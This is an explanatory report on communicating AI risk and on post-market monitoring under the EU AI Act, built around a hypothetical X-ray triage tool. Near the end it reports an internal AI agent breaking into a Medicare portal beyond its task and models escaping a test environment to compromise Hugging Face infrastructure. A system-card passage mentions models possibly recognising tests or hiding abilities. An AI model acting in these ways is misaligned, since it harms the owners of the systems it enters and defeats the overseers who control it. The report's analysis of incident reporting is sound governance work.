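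People also respond differently to a risk depending on whether the sentence counts successes or failures. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) described the results of surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of the physicians who read survival rates, 84% preferred surgery, compared with only 50% of those who read the matching death rates, so medical training evidently didn't prevent this effect. "98% sensitive" also counts successes, and a provider selling a product will be drawn to it. Giving both the success and failure rates in one sentence would avoid the problem.

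Words convey risk less accurately than numbers. European drug leaflets use fixed terms for side effects, in which "common" means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, studied 120 people taking cholesterol-lowering drugs. Those who read that constipation was "common" put its likelihood at 34% on average, while those who read the true figure of 2.5% put it at 8%. For a "rare" side effect with a true rate of 0.04%, the averages were 18% and 2%. Even the people given the true figures overestimated both risks.

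### Whether users act on what they read

A hospital's doctors may fully understand a warning and still follow the tool's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system that displayed high or low certainty. Some participants also saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, others saw an explanation of its verdict, and the rest saw no explanation.

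The certainty display shifted people's confidence in the right direction, but only slightly. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence in their decisions was about 5.9 when the system was certain and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it wasn't. Neither kind of explanation had a measurable effect on confidence or on how much people reported relying on the system. People were only 0.04 to 0.22 points less confident when the advice was wrong than when it was right, depending on the group. These results are self-reported, so they don't show how often people followed wrong advice.

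General disclaimers may have even less effect. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages on finance, medicine and AI, and collected 378 sets of ratings. Each passage had no disclaimer, one at the top, or one at the end in plain or bold type. The disclaimer's position made no statistically significant difference to how much people felt it had influenced them. Some participants took the AI disclaimer ("may be inaccurate or incomplete") as a sign of honesty, and one said it made them more confident in the text.

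The experiment is small, and its main measure is doubtful because people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, only slightly below the 3.23 to 3.40 from those who saw one. The evidence that disclaimers raise trust also comes mainly from a few written comments. Still, the wording in the study resembles what many chatbots display, and it gives readers nothing to act on.

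More specific information looks more promising. In the traffic-light trial described earlier, physicians diagnosed better when they saw how accurate the AI's advice was likely to be. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations helped people most when they showed where and why the AI might fail. For chest X-rays, *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer* cites research suggesting that radiologists trained to expect both false alarms and misses are less influenced by wrong results. The paper also found recurring causes of false alarms, such as nipple shadows and blood vessels seen end-on. A provider could include X-rays showing these in its training material instead of a sentence about possible inaccuracy.

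The effect of a warning also depends on who reads it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and didn't change for very experienced ones. Article 9(5) requires providers to consider the knowledge and experience they can expect of a deployer. If the X-ray provider tested its warning on senior radiologists, it would therefore learn little about how a junior doctor on the night shift would respond.

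Developers who display confidence scores usually try to calibrate them, so that the system is right in about 80% of the cases it marks as 80% certain. However, calibrated scores may not lead to the best decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) compared calibrated and uncalibrated scores with scores further adjusted using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people distort probabilities. People made better decisions with the adjusted scores. The paper also cites a 2022 study in which presenting AI models as more confident than they were could improve people's final decisions.

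The number that leads to the best decision isn't always the true one. If a score is used only to get a doctor to look again, a provider might defend adjusting it, just as it might defend choosing a louder alarm. But the provider can't defend adjusting a miss rate that it discloses to a hospital, because the hospital needs the true rate to work out its own risk.

The provider of the X-ray tool should not assume that the printed warning reduces risk until it has tested the warning. It could run a simulated night shift in which some doctors see the warning beside the image and others don't, and count how many in each group send an ill patient home. Unless the warning prevents at least two thirds of the harm in this scenario, the tool stays above the limit of 1 harm a year.

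### What vendors publish

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined the public documentation of 14 AI products for radiology that had passed European certification. The researchers asked 55 questions about each product, on topics such as training data, validation and limits on use, and gave full, half or no marks depending on how much of the answer they could find. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. The documentation contained few warnings about particular patient groups or medical settings.

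The study covers public documents, and vendors may give hospitals more complete instructions after a sale. But hospitals compare products before they buy. If only one vendor publishes that its tool misses 5 in 100 collapses on portable images, it may look worse than a rival tool whose vendor never measured this or did not publish the result. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts the more honest vendor at a disadvantage, which is an argument for requiring every vendor to answer the same questions.

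### People who never see the instructions

Article 13 concerns information for deployers, not for people affected by the system, such as the patient whose image waits in the queue or the applicant whose CV the filter rejects. The sentence that lawmakers deleted from Article 9 wouldn't have covered them either.

Other parts of the Act give them some information, though little of it concerns risk. According to the European Commission, Article 50 has required providers since 2 August 2026 to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with one. A patient doesn't interact with the X-ray tool, and an applicant may never interact with the filter. Once the high-risk rules apply, an employer that uses such a filter will also have to tell applicants about it. Under Article 86, as summarised by the law firm Taylor Wessing, people can then ask the deployer to explain the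 role of AI in a decision that seriously harms them. This right covers the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes the hiring filter but not the X-ray tool.

The explanation also comes after the rejection and covers only one case. Suppose the filter disadvantages applicants educated abroad. The vendor may have to give the employer each group's selection rate, but an applicant who asks for an explanation might learn only that her experience was a weak match. She can't see that the filter treats her group worse, and the employer has no incentive to tell her.

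Most applicants couldn't do much with such figures, since they can't choose which filter an employer uses, but a trade union or an equality body could use them to compare vendors and support a complaint. For patients, information for safety may be more useful than a statistic. A patient waiting in an emergency department can't choose another queue, but staff could tell her that no radiologist has read her X-ray yet and that she should call a nurse if her breathing gets worse.

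### Disclosure and blame

Critics suspect that providers write disclosures to protect themselves in court. A provider can list every conceivable failure and, after an accident, point out that its disclosure mentioned the one that occurred. The AI Act seems to help the provider, because deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions when using them. If a night-shift doctor sends home a patient with a collapsed lung, the provider can cite the sentence about missing flags, even though it designed the screen that misled her.

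A warning doesn't release the provider from its duty to reduce the risk by design. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its recitals explain that a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe, and that a manufacturer can't escape liability by listing every possible side effect. Disclosure can also work against the provider, because a hospital that was promised 2 misses in 100 and finds 10 can cite the written figure.

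This answers the legal objection better than the practical one, because the hospital may discipline the doctor before any court hears the case. It seems fair to expect users to deal with a risk only if they can do something about it at the time. A hospital's management can act on the higher miss rate of portable scanners because it buys the equipment and plans the staffing. A doctor with 30 patients and no radiologist on site has few options, so telling her about the risk mostly changes who feels responsible.

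### System cards

Developers of general-purpose models can't write instructions for a single use, so many instead publish a system card, which describes a new model's abilities, the tests it went through and the risks its developer sees. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. In the system card, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from misalignment at "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the rating.

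Readers can't easily tell what levels of risk "low" rules out. In April, Anthropic described the risk from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5, which had given the risk as "low" when the detailed section had it as "very low". A misprint of 10% for 1% would have been easier to notice. By November, the label for the newest model was "low". Readers can see that the company thinks the risk has risen since the spring, but not whether it has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

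The problem grows when an argument combines several such words. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely". It adds that, if such misalignment exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two readers could both believe they agree with the company but have different probabilities in mind. One might take these as 1% and 70%, which leaves a 0.3% chance of such misalignment without effective mitigation. The other might take them as 5% and 55%, which leaves 2.25%, more than seven times as much.

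Anthropic could state what range it means by "very unlikely", such as 0.1% to 2%, so that readers would know what claim they were disputing. It has a reasonable excuse for not giving a precise figure, since nobody has the data for one and a false figure would be worse than a vague word. A range would avoid both false precision and vagueness.

The text around a risk label is often more useful than the label itself. The August report lists ways its conclusion could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes or hiding abilities. In April, Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not consider them a significant danger in Mythos Preview, but it wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models, an admission that outsiders can follow up on.

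System cards are weaker on which results would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data on biological threats but doesn't make clear what higher result would have crossed its next threshold. He thinks the company's decisions are mostly good but ultimately based on impressions. A developer could address much of this complaint by publishing its acceptability criteria in advance.

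Outside evaluators can add credibility, depending on the conditions they work under. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, contributed a section to the Mythos 5.2 card. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR based this on access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR itself disclosed this arrangement, and refers readers to its own later assessment, which draws on much more internal information.

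A system card serves a different purpose from the X-ray tool's instructions. The people a catastrophe would harm depend on researchers, journalists and regulators to read the card and object. A company that builds a recruitment filter on the model also needs to know, for example, how often the model underrates CVs from applicants educated abroad. A "low" misalignment risk rating doesn't cover this, so the company has to run its own tests before it can write instructions for employers.

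## Post-market monitoring: finding out what happens in use

The provider of the X-ray tool tested it on images from the scanners that hospitals had at the time. Suppose the example hospital replaces its scanners. The new images look slightly different, and the share of collapsed lungs that the tool flags falls from 98% to 93%. The software shows no error message, and the urgent queue looks the same. Post-market monitoring is meant to detect such changes. It is easy to confuse with three related activities.

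| Activity | Who does it | Purpose | After the scanner change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system, automatically | To record events | Stores each image's score and waiting time |
| Post-market monitoring | The provider | To check whether the system still performs as assessed | Compares flags with radiologists' findings |
| Incident reporting | The provider | To tell an authority about a serious harm | Begins only if a missed patient comes to serious harm |
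| Market surveillance | A public authority | To enforce the rules | May lead to an order to correct or withdraw the tool |

A provider that never compares its logs with what happened to the patients isn't monitoring, even if the logs are complete. Incident reports can't replace monitoring, because somebody has to be hurt before there is anything to report. If each miss has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, the fall to 93% would cause about one more serious injury a year, so the hospital could use the new scanners for many months before anyone had an incident to report.

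### What Article 72 requires

*Article 72*, in the European Commission's consolidated text as of July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data must also let the provider check that the system still meets the AI Act's other requirements, including those on risk management. For the X-ray tool, the provider would need data on how long unflagged images wait as well as accuracy figures, because the risk estimate depends on both.

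The weak point of post-market monitoring is the provider's access to data. Article 72 of the EU AI Act refers to data that "may be provided by deployers" or that the provider may collect from other sources. Article 26 tells deployers to monitor the system and to inform the provider "where relevant", but neither article expressly obliges a hospital, for example, to share its radiologists' findings. The provider can ask for such data in the sales contract, when it still has something to offer in return. The monitoring duty also excludes sensitive operational data of law-enforcement deployers, so the provider of a police tool may learn little about the tool's mistakes.

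Where relevant, the provider must analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. Suppose the hospital buys a second tool, from another company, that moves suspected lung cancers up the same queue. Both tools may stay as accurate as before, while images that neither flags wait longer than either company assumed. The provider could detect this only with data on the queue itself.

The provider sets out its methods in a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The 2026 amendments replaced the binding template with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the rules start to apply to stand-alone systems such as recruitment filters, so a vendor that waits for the template will have little time to negotiate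 data access with its customers.

Makers of regulated products may build the Act's requirements into their existing monitoring systems. For medical devices, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group published guidance on monitoring, MDCG 2025-10, on 19 December 2025. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR* that manufacturers should start on the monitoring plan during product development. The plan has to specify what they will monitor, how often and by which methods, with reasons for the choice. They continue collecting data until the last device sold reaches the end of its intended lifetime. The group also expects manufacturers to compare their results with those of similar devices. Some manufacturers, especially those making higher-risk or novel devices, may have to generate new data from real use.

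### Serious incidents under Article 73

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms that the Act lists. These are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link with its system, or the reasonable likelihood of one. There is also a final deadline, which runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

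| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider may send an incomplete report to meet the reporting deadlines and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, because an update installed just after a death, for example, could erase the evidence. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

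The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on these duties. The European Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). It doesn't appear to have published a final version. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that already reflects the 2026 amendments.

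The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines a malfunction to include a failure to uphold the performance stated in the technical documentation. If the documentation states 98%, the fall to 93% is a malfunction, but no report is due under Article 73 until it leads to serious harm. The link to the harm can be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, an incorrect analysis of a medical image leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. The draft excludes errors from unexpected use but includes foreseeable misuse, so it would probably cover the night-shift doctor who trusts a missing flag.

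The Act's definition covers even minor infringements of fundamental rights, but the Commission's draft would make infringements reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". This spares authorities many minor reports. However, a recruitment vendor has nothing to report until somebody compares thousands of decisions, so incident reporting for this kind of harm depends on monitoring.

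Hospitals and other deployers would have to inform the provider of a serious incident within 24 hours. If the provider didn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would take on its duties. The X-ray tool is mostly outside this system because, under Article 73, providers of medical devices report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. If a patient died after a missed flag, the maker would report it under medical-device law.

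### Signals and what they miss

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Problems that users notice and take the trouble to report | Errors nobody noticed, and users who quietly stopped relying on the tool |
| Overrides, when a person rejects the output | False alarms | Missed cases, and wrong advice that people accept |
| Input drift, a change in the data going in | New scanners or a different mix of patients | Whether the change affects accuracy |
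| Output drift, a change in the results coming out | A jump in the share of images flagged | Errors that barely change the total |
| Confirmed outcomes | The actual miss rate | Cases whose outcome arrives late or never |

Radiologists probably wouldn't complain if the tool missed cases from the new scanners, because they would find a collapsed lung in the routine queue, as they did before the hospital had the tool. Overrides wouldn't reveal these misses either, because a radiologist can only dismiss a flag that appears. A fall in overrides may mean that the tool has improved or that people have stopped checking it.

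Monitoring output drift wouldn't reveal the problem either. The tool raises about 907 flags a month, most of them false, and chance moves that total by around 28 in either direction. After the scanner change, the tool would flag about four fewer collapsed lungs a month, which is too small a drop to distinguish from chance variation unless the new scanners also changed the number of false alarms.

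Input drift would be the fastest signal. If the image files record which scanner was used, the software could detect a new scanner model on the first day. But a hospital's scanners, settings and patients change all the time, and most changes do no harm, so the provider still has to find out whether this one does.

Some changes leave the inputs the same. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes, from concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and the right answer changes. Suppose a new guideline tells radiologists to treat very small collapses as urgent. The images and the flags look the same as last month, but the tool now misses more of the urgent cases.

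Single cases are also of little use for judging a system that gives probabilities. If a device puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80% and she doesn't have it, nobody can tell from her case whether the device was wrong. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, as in an example by Babic and colleagues, it is clearly miscalibrated. Detecting this requires confirmed outcomes for the whole group.

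### How quickly an alarm would catch the new scanners

About 83 of the hospital's images a month show a collapsed lung. At 98% the tool misses 1.7 of them on average, and at 93% it misses 5.8. The number varies by chance from month to month, so the provider has to decide how many misses should set off an alarm. If the misses are independent, their number roughly follows the Poisson distribution, a formula for counts of rare events. With m misses expected, the probability of exactly k is:

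P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

Adding up these probabilities shows how different alarms would perform:

| Alarm goes off at | Normal months with a false alarm | Bad months caught |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more misses | 9% | 83% |
| 6 or more misses | 0.7% | 53% |
| 8 or more misses | 0.03% | 23% |

With the alarm set at six, a hospital would get a false alarm about once in eleven years but would detect the fall in only about half of the bad months. There is about an 11% chance that three bad months in a row would pass without an alarm. In those three months, the tool would have missed around a dozen more collapsed lungs than it would have on the old scanners.

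An alarm at four would detect a problem sooner, but it would also go off falsely about once a year. Even an alarm at six would go off falsely about every six weeks for a provider serving 100 such hospitals, and staff who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully.

More data would reduce false alarms and catch more real problems. Over three months, the provider would expect 5 misses in normal conditions and 17.5 after the fall. An alarm set at 12 or more misses would go off falsely in about 0.5% of normal quarters and catch 93% of bad ones. Three hospitals with the same new scanners would supply as many cases in one month, so the provider has good reason to collect the data centrally. But if only one of the three had the new scanners, an alarm based on the combined data would catch the problem in only 21% of months. The provider should therefore group the data by scanner model.

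### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The calculation assumes that every missed collapse is discovered. In practice, a radiologist may overlook a small collapse that the tool also missed, and then nobody records an error. A patient who is sent home may go to a different hospital a week later, and the first hospital may not learn of the miss. If only half of the misses are discovered, the alarm at six detects the fall in about 8% of bad months instead of 53%. Lowering the alarm to four would raise this to a third, with false alarms in about 1% of normal months. The provider would make this change only if it knew that half of the misses went undiscovered.

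A random sample of images would have to be large to find many of the collapsed lungs that the tool misses. Before the scanner change, it missed 20 a year among 89,120 unflagged images, so a sample of 1,000 of those images would include a missed case only about a fifth of the time. Searching all the radiologists' reports for "collapsed lung" and comparing the results with the tool's flags would find far more, but not the cases that the radiologists also overlooked.

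Some outcomes can't be monitored because they never happen. An employer doesn't find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so the vendor of a recruitment filter can't identify wrongful rejections by comparing scores with job performance. It can instead monitor differences in selection rates between groups, or occasionally let a random sample of low-scoring applicants through to an interview.

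A correct alert can also look like a false alarm if treatment prevents the outcome it predicted. Suppose a hospital alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and 30 of the 40 do not deteriorate. The records then show 10 correct alarms and 90 false ones, although 40 were correct. A provider that retrained the alarm on these records would teach it to ignore patients like those 30.

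The X-ray tool mostly avoids this problem when the provider measures misses, because a collapsed lung is visible on the image whatever the doctors do next. The problem returns if the provider measures injuries. Providers can address it by running a system silently for a while, recording its alerts without showing them. The alerts then can't affect care, but patients lose a possible benefit, and the silent run becomes hard to justify once doctors know that the alerts help. Providers can also compare hospitals that adopt the system at different times.

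An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became the standard example of how long poor performance can go unnoticed. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the alarm, made by the US health-records company Epic, when Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared its scores with the records of 27,697 patients. At the threshold they studied, the alarm missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63 at telling patients with sepsis from others, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

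Epic released a revised model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. In 2024, another Michigan team reported that the original model did about as well as chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors acted on a suspicion of sepsis. Some of its apparent skill had come from traces of the doctors' own judgement in the records. Treatment can therefore make a system look better than it is, as well as worse, as in the example of the 100 patients. Monitoring has to record when each prediction was made as well as whether it came true.

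### Reports and recalls of medical AI in the United States

The United States has the longest public record of problems with medical AI. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues studied 823 AI devices that the agency had cleared and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor accounted for 594 of them. Only two reports carried the FDA's product code for software that triages medical images, the code that best matches the X-ray tool.

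The small number of reports could mean that triage software rarely harms anyone, or that harms go unreported because hospitals are unlikely to see a missed flag as a device malfunction. The database also doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate a rate from the reports. Babic and colleagues add that the two products with the most reports may have the most conscientious manufacturers.

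The reports often contain too little information to learn from. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Location matters a lot for AI because the same software can perform well in one hospital and badly in another. The categories can also mislead. The manufacturer classified two events as deaths, but neither report linked the death to the device. In another case, a company reported an injury after a heart scan analysis was wrongly negative, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

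Recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a product, are a second source of evidence about problems in use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices had been recalled in 182 events, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. The recall came within a year of the device's clearance in 43% of events, about double the rate for all devices that used the same route to market. If this pattern holds elsewhere, providers should monitor most closely in the first months after release.

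Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This suggests that some faults reach patients because nobody looked for them earlier. However, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices and had 92% of the recalls. They may launch products too quickly, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or have more customers and better systems for finding faults.

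In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same list but counted only 43 recalled devices out of 903. They also searched the safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. Problems with how people used a device were associated with about three times the risk of recall, and missing study information with 1.4 times. But both uncertainty ranges include no effect (0.97 to 10.71 and 0.84 to 3.52), so these two findings are weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest.

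In the same study, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had neither an adverse-event report nor a European safety notice that the researchers could match to them. Some manufacturers may have found the fault themselves before it hurt anyone, which is how monitoring should work. In other cases, users may have noticed a problem without reporting it, or the researchers may have failed to match the names. An authority that relied on these public reports would have had no warning of about half the recalls.

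*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates were lower than for other devices that took the same route to market. The lower rates don't establish that medical AI is safer, because its errors can be harder to notice. A nurse will notice a broken pump but can't tell that a probability is wrong just by looking at it.

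### Evidence from AI incidents in general

Outside medicine, most of the evidence comes from press reports. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) analysed 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They searched the records, using keywords and other details, for signs of the measures that the AI Act and two other frameworks call for. In 77% of incidents, they found no evidence of post-market monitoring as Article 72 describes it. Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 problems through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts uncovered the rest.

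These numbers don't show that 77% of companies had no monitoring. News stories rarely mention a company's internal checks, and Article 72 did not yet apply to the systems. Problems that companies catch and fix quietly don't usually reach a public database, so the 5% figure for internal detection is probably an underestimate.

Mumtaz and colleagues put more weight on another comparison. They rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the others. But one of their indicators of compliance was how an incident was detected, so internally detected incidents were likely to score well by definition. The comparison therefore can't show that internal monitoring leads to better compliance. The study's more useful finding is that the public usually hears about AI failures from outsiders.

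### Why reports fail to arrive

Providers often can't see what happens to the people their systems affect. When a hospital uses a system, for example, the hospital holds the patient records, and privacy law and its own lawyers may prevent it from sharing them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, widen existing information gaps between a model's developer, the company that builds a product on the model, and the deployer. If an agent fails at a customer's task, the customer sees the result, but the product company may hold the log, and the model's developer may be the one who can explain the failure.

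Even with full access, people may not trace a harm to the AI. A doctor may record a "late diagnosis" without mentioning the queue. Suppose that 3 in 100 patients with a collapsed lung suffer lasting injury even when a radiologist reads the image promptly, and that a missed flag raises this to 5 in 100. Three of those five would have been injured anyway, so in any one case the tool is probably not the cause. A hospital that reported only cases where the tool was probably the cause would report none of them, although the missed flags injured two patients in every 100. The AI Act's standard, a "reasonable likelihood" of a link, seems lower, but a doctor still has to consider the tool as a possible cause.

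Firms and their customers also have reasons to stay silent. A report can lead to a recall, a lawsuit or an unfavourable comparison with a competitor that reports nothing. A hospital that reports a missed collapse draws attention to its own long queue. Doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it rather than report it, as Babic and colleagues point out, because nobody thinks of uselessness as a reportable event. Penalties for late reports help only if an authority can find out that an incident happened.

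A case in Australia shows how long the news can take to travel even when a company decides to share it. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

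| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
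| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports the prime minister saying that, as far as the government knew, it hadn't accessed personal information either. But for nearly three months, the agency didn't know that its portal had a security flaw that others could have exploited.

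The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. The company evidently had the June records, but nobody had reviewed them closely enough to spot it. OpenAI found the breach by going back over billions of training and evaluation runs, which it did only after another incident in July, when its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

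OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Article 73 allows incomplete first reports so that companies need not finish investigating before they report. Its ordinary 15-day limit, counted from 12 August, would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. The email went to an inbox for public tips, which staff checked once a day, so it waited another day and a half.

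Article 73 wouldn't have applied to the breach even in Europe, because the agent was an internal model and not a high-risk system on the market. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and OpenAI told that office about the Hugging Face incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. If an agent enters a government system but does little damage, the incident could easily fall below the reporting threshold, even though the next agent to find the same weakness might do far more damage.

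## How field data change the risk assessment

When a hospital reports that a patient came to harm, the provider of the X-ray tool has to work out which part of its risk assessment was wrong. Field data can change the assessment in four ways.

| What changes | Observation in use |
|---|---|
| The list of scenarios | Ward doctors used to phone the radiologist about a worrying patient. Some have stopped, because they expect the tool to move urgent images forward. |
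| A likelihood | After the scanner change, the tool misses 70 collapsed lungs a year instead of 20. |
| A severity | The provider had assumed that shorter delays only lengthen a hospital stay, but some of these patients are still breathless a year later. |
| A judgement of acceptability | A competitor's tool raises half as many false alarms in the same hospitals, so the provider can no longer argue that a further reduction isn't feasible. |

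Putting an observation in the wrong row can lead to the wrong remedy. If the provider recorded the patients harmed by the missing phone calls as ordinary missed flags, it would raise its estimate for the delay scenario and perhaps lower the tool's threshold again, when it should have told wards to keep calling.

### Updating the chance of harm

The provider had put P2, the chance that a missed collapse leads to serious harm, at 2%. Suppose the hospital then follows up 40 patients whose collapse the tool missed and finds that the delay seriously harmed three of them. On their own, these cases give a rate of 7.5%. But the sample is small. Even if the true rate were 2%, about one in 22 samples of this size would include three or more seriously harmed patients.

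Bayesian updating combines the earlier estimate with the new cases. The provider first expresses its belief as a probability distribution, called the prior. A Beta(2, 98) distribution has an average of 2% and carries the weight of 100 observed cases, two of them with harm. It puts P2 between about 0.2% and 5.5% with 95% probability. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior for each possible value p by the probability of the new data at that value. Leaving out constants:

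p(1 − p)⁹⁷ × p³(1 − p)³⁷ = p⁴(1 − p)¹³⁴

The result is a Beta(5, 135) distribution, so the update amounts to adding the new cases to the old ones:

P2 = (2 + 3) / (100 + 40) = 5/140 ≈ 3.6%

With 70 missed cases a year, that makes 2.5 serious harms, compared with the 0.4 the provider had judged acceptable. The 95% range for P2 is now about 1.2% to 7.2%, or 0.8 to 5 harms a year, so even the low end is above the provider's limit of 0.5 for a single hazard. Across all four known hazards, the tool would cause about 3.3 serious harms a year, more than the 3 it was supposed to prevent.

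The result depends on how much weight the provider gives its earlier estimate:

| Weight of the prior, in cases | P2 after the update | Harms a year with 70 misses | Harms a year with 20 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (new cases only) | 7.5% | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.4% | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.6% | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited (new cases ignored) | 2% | 1.4 | 0.4 |

After the scanner change, the choice of weight alters the estimate almost fourfold but doesn't change whether the risk is acceptable, because 70 misses a year exceed the limit even at the old P2. If the hospital had kept its old scanners and the tool still missed 20 a year, the tool would have passed at 0.44 with a weight of 1,000 and failed at 0.71 with a weight of 100. The provider should therefore record the weight before release, along with its acceptability criteria.

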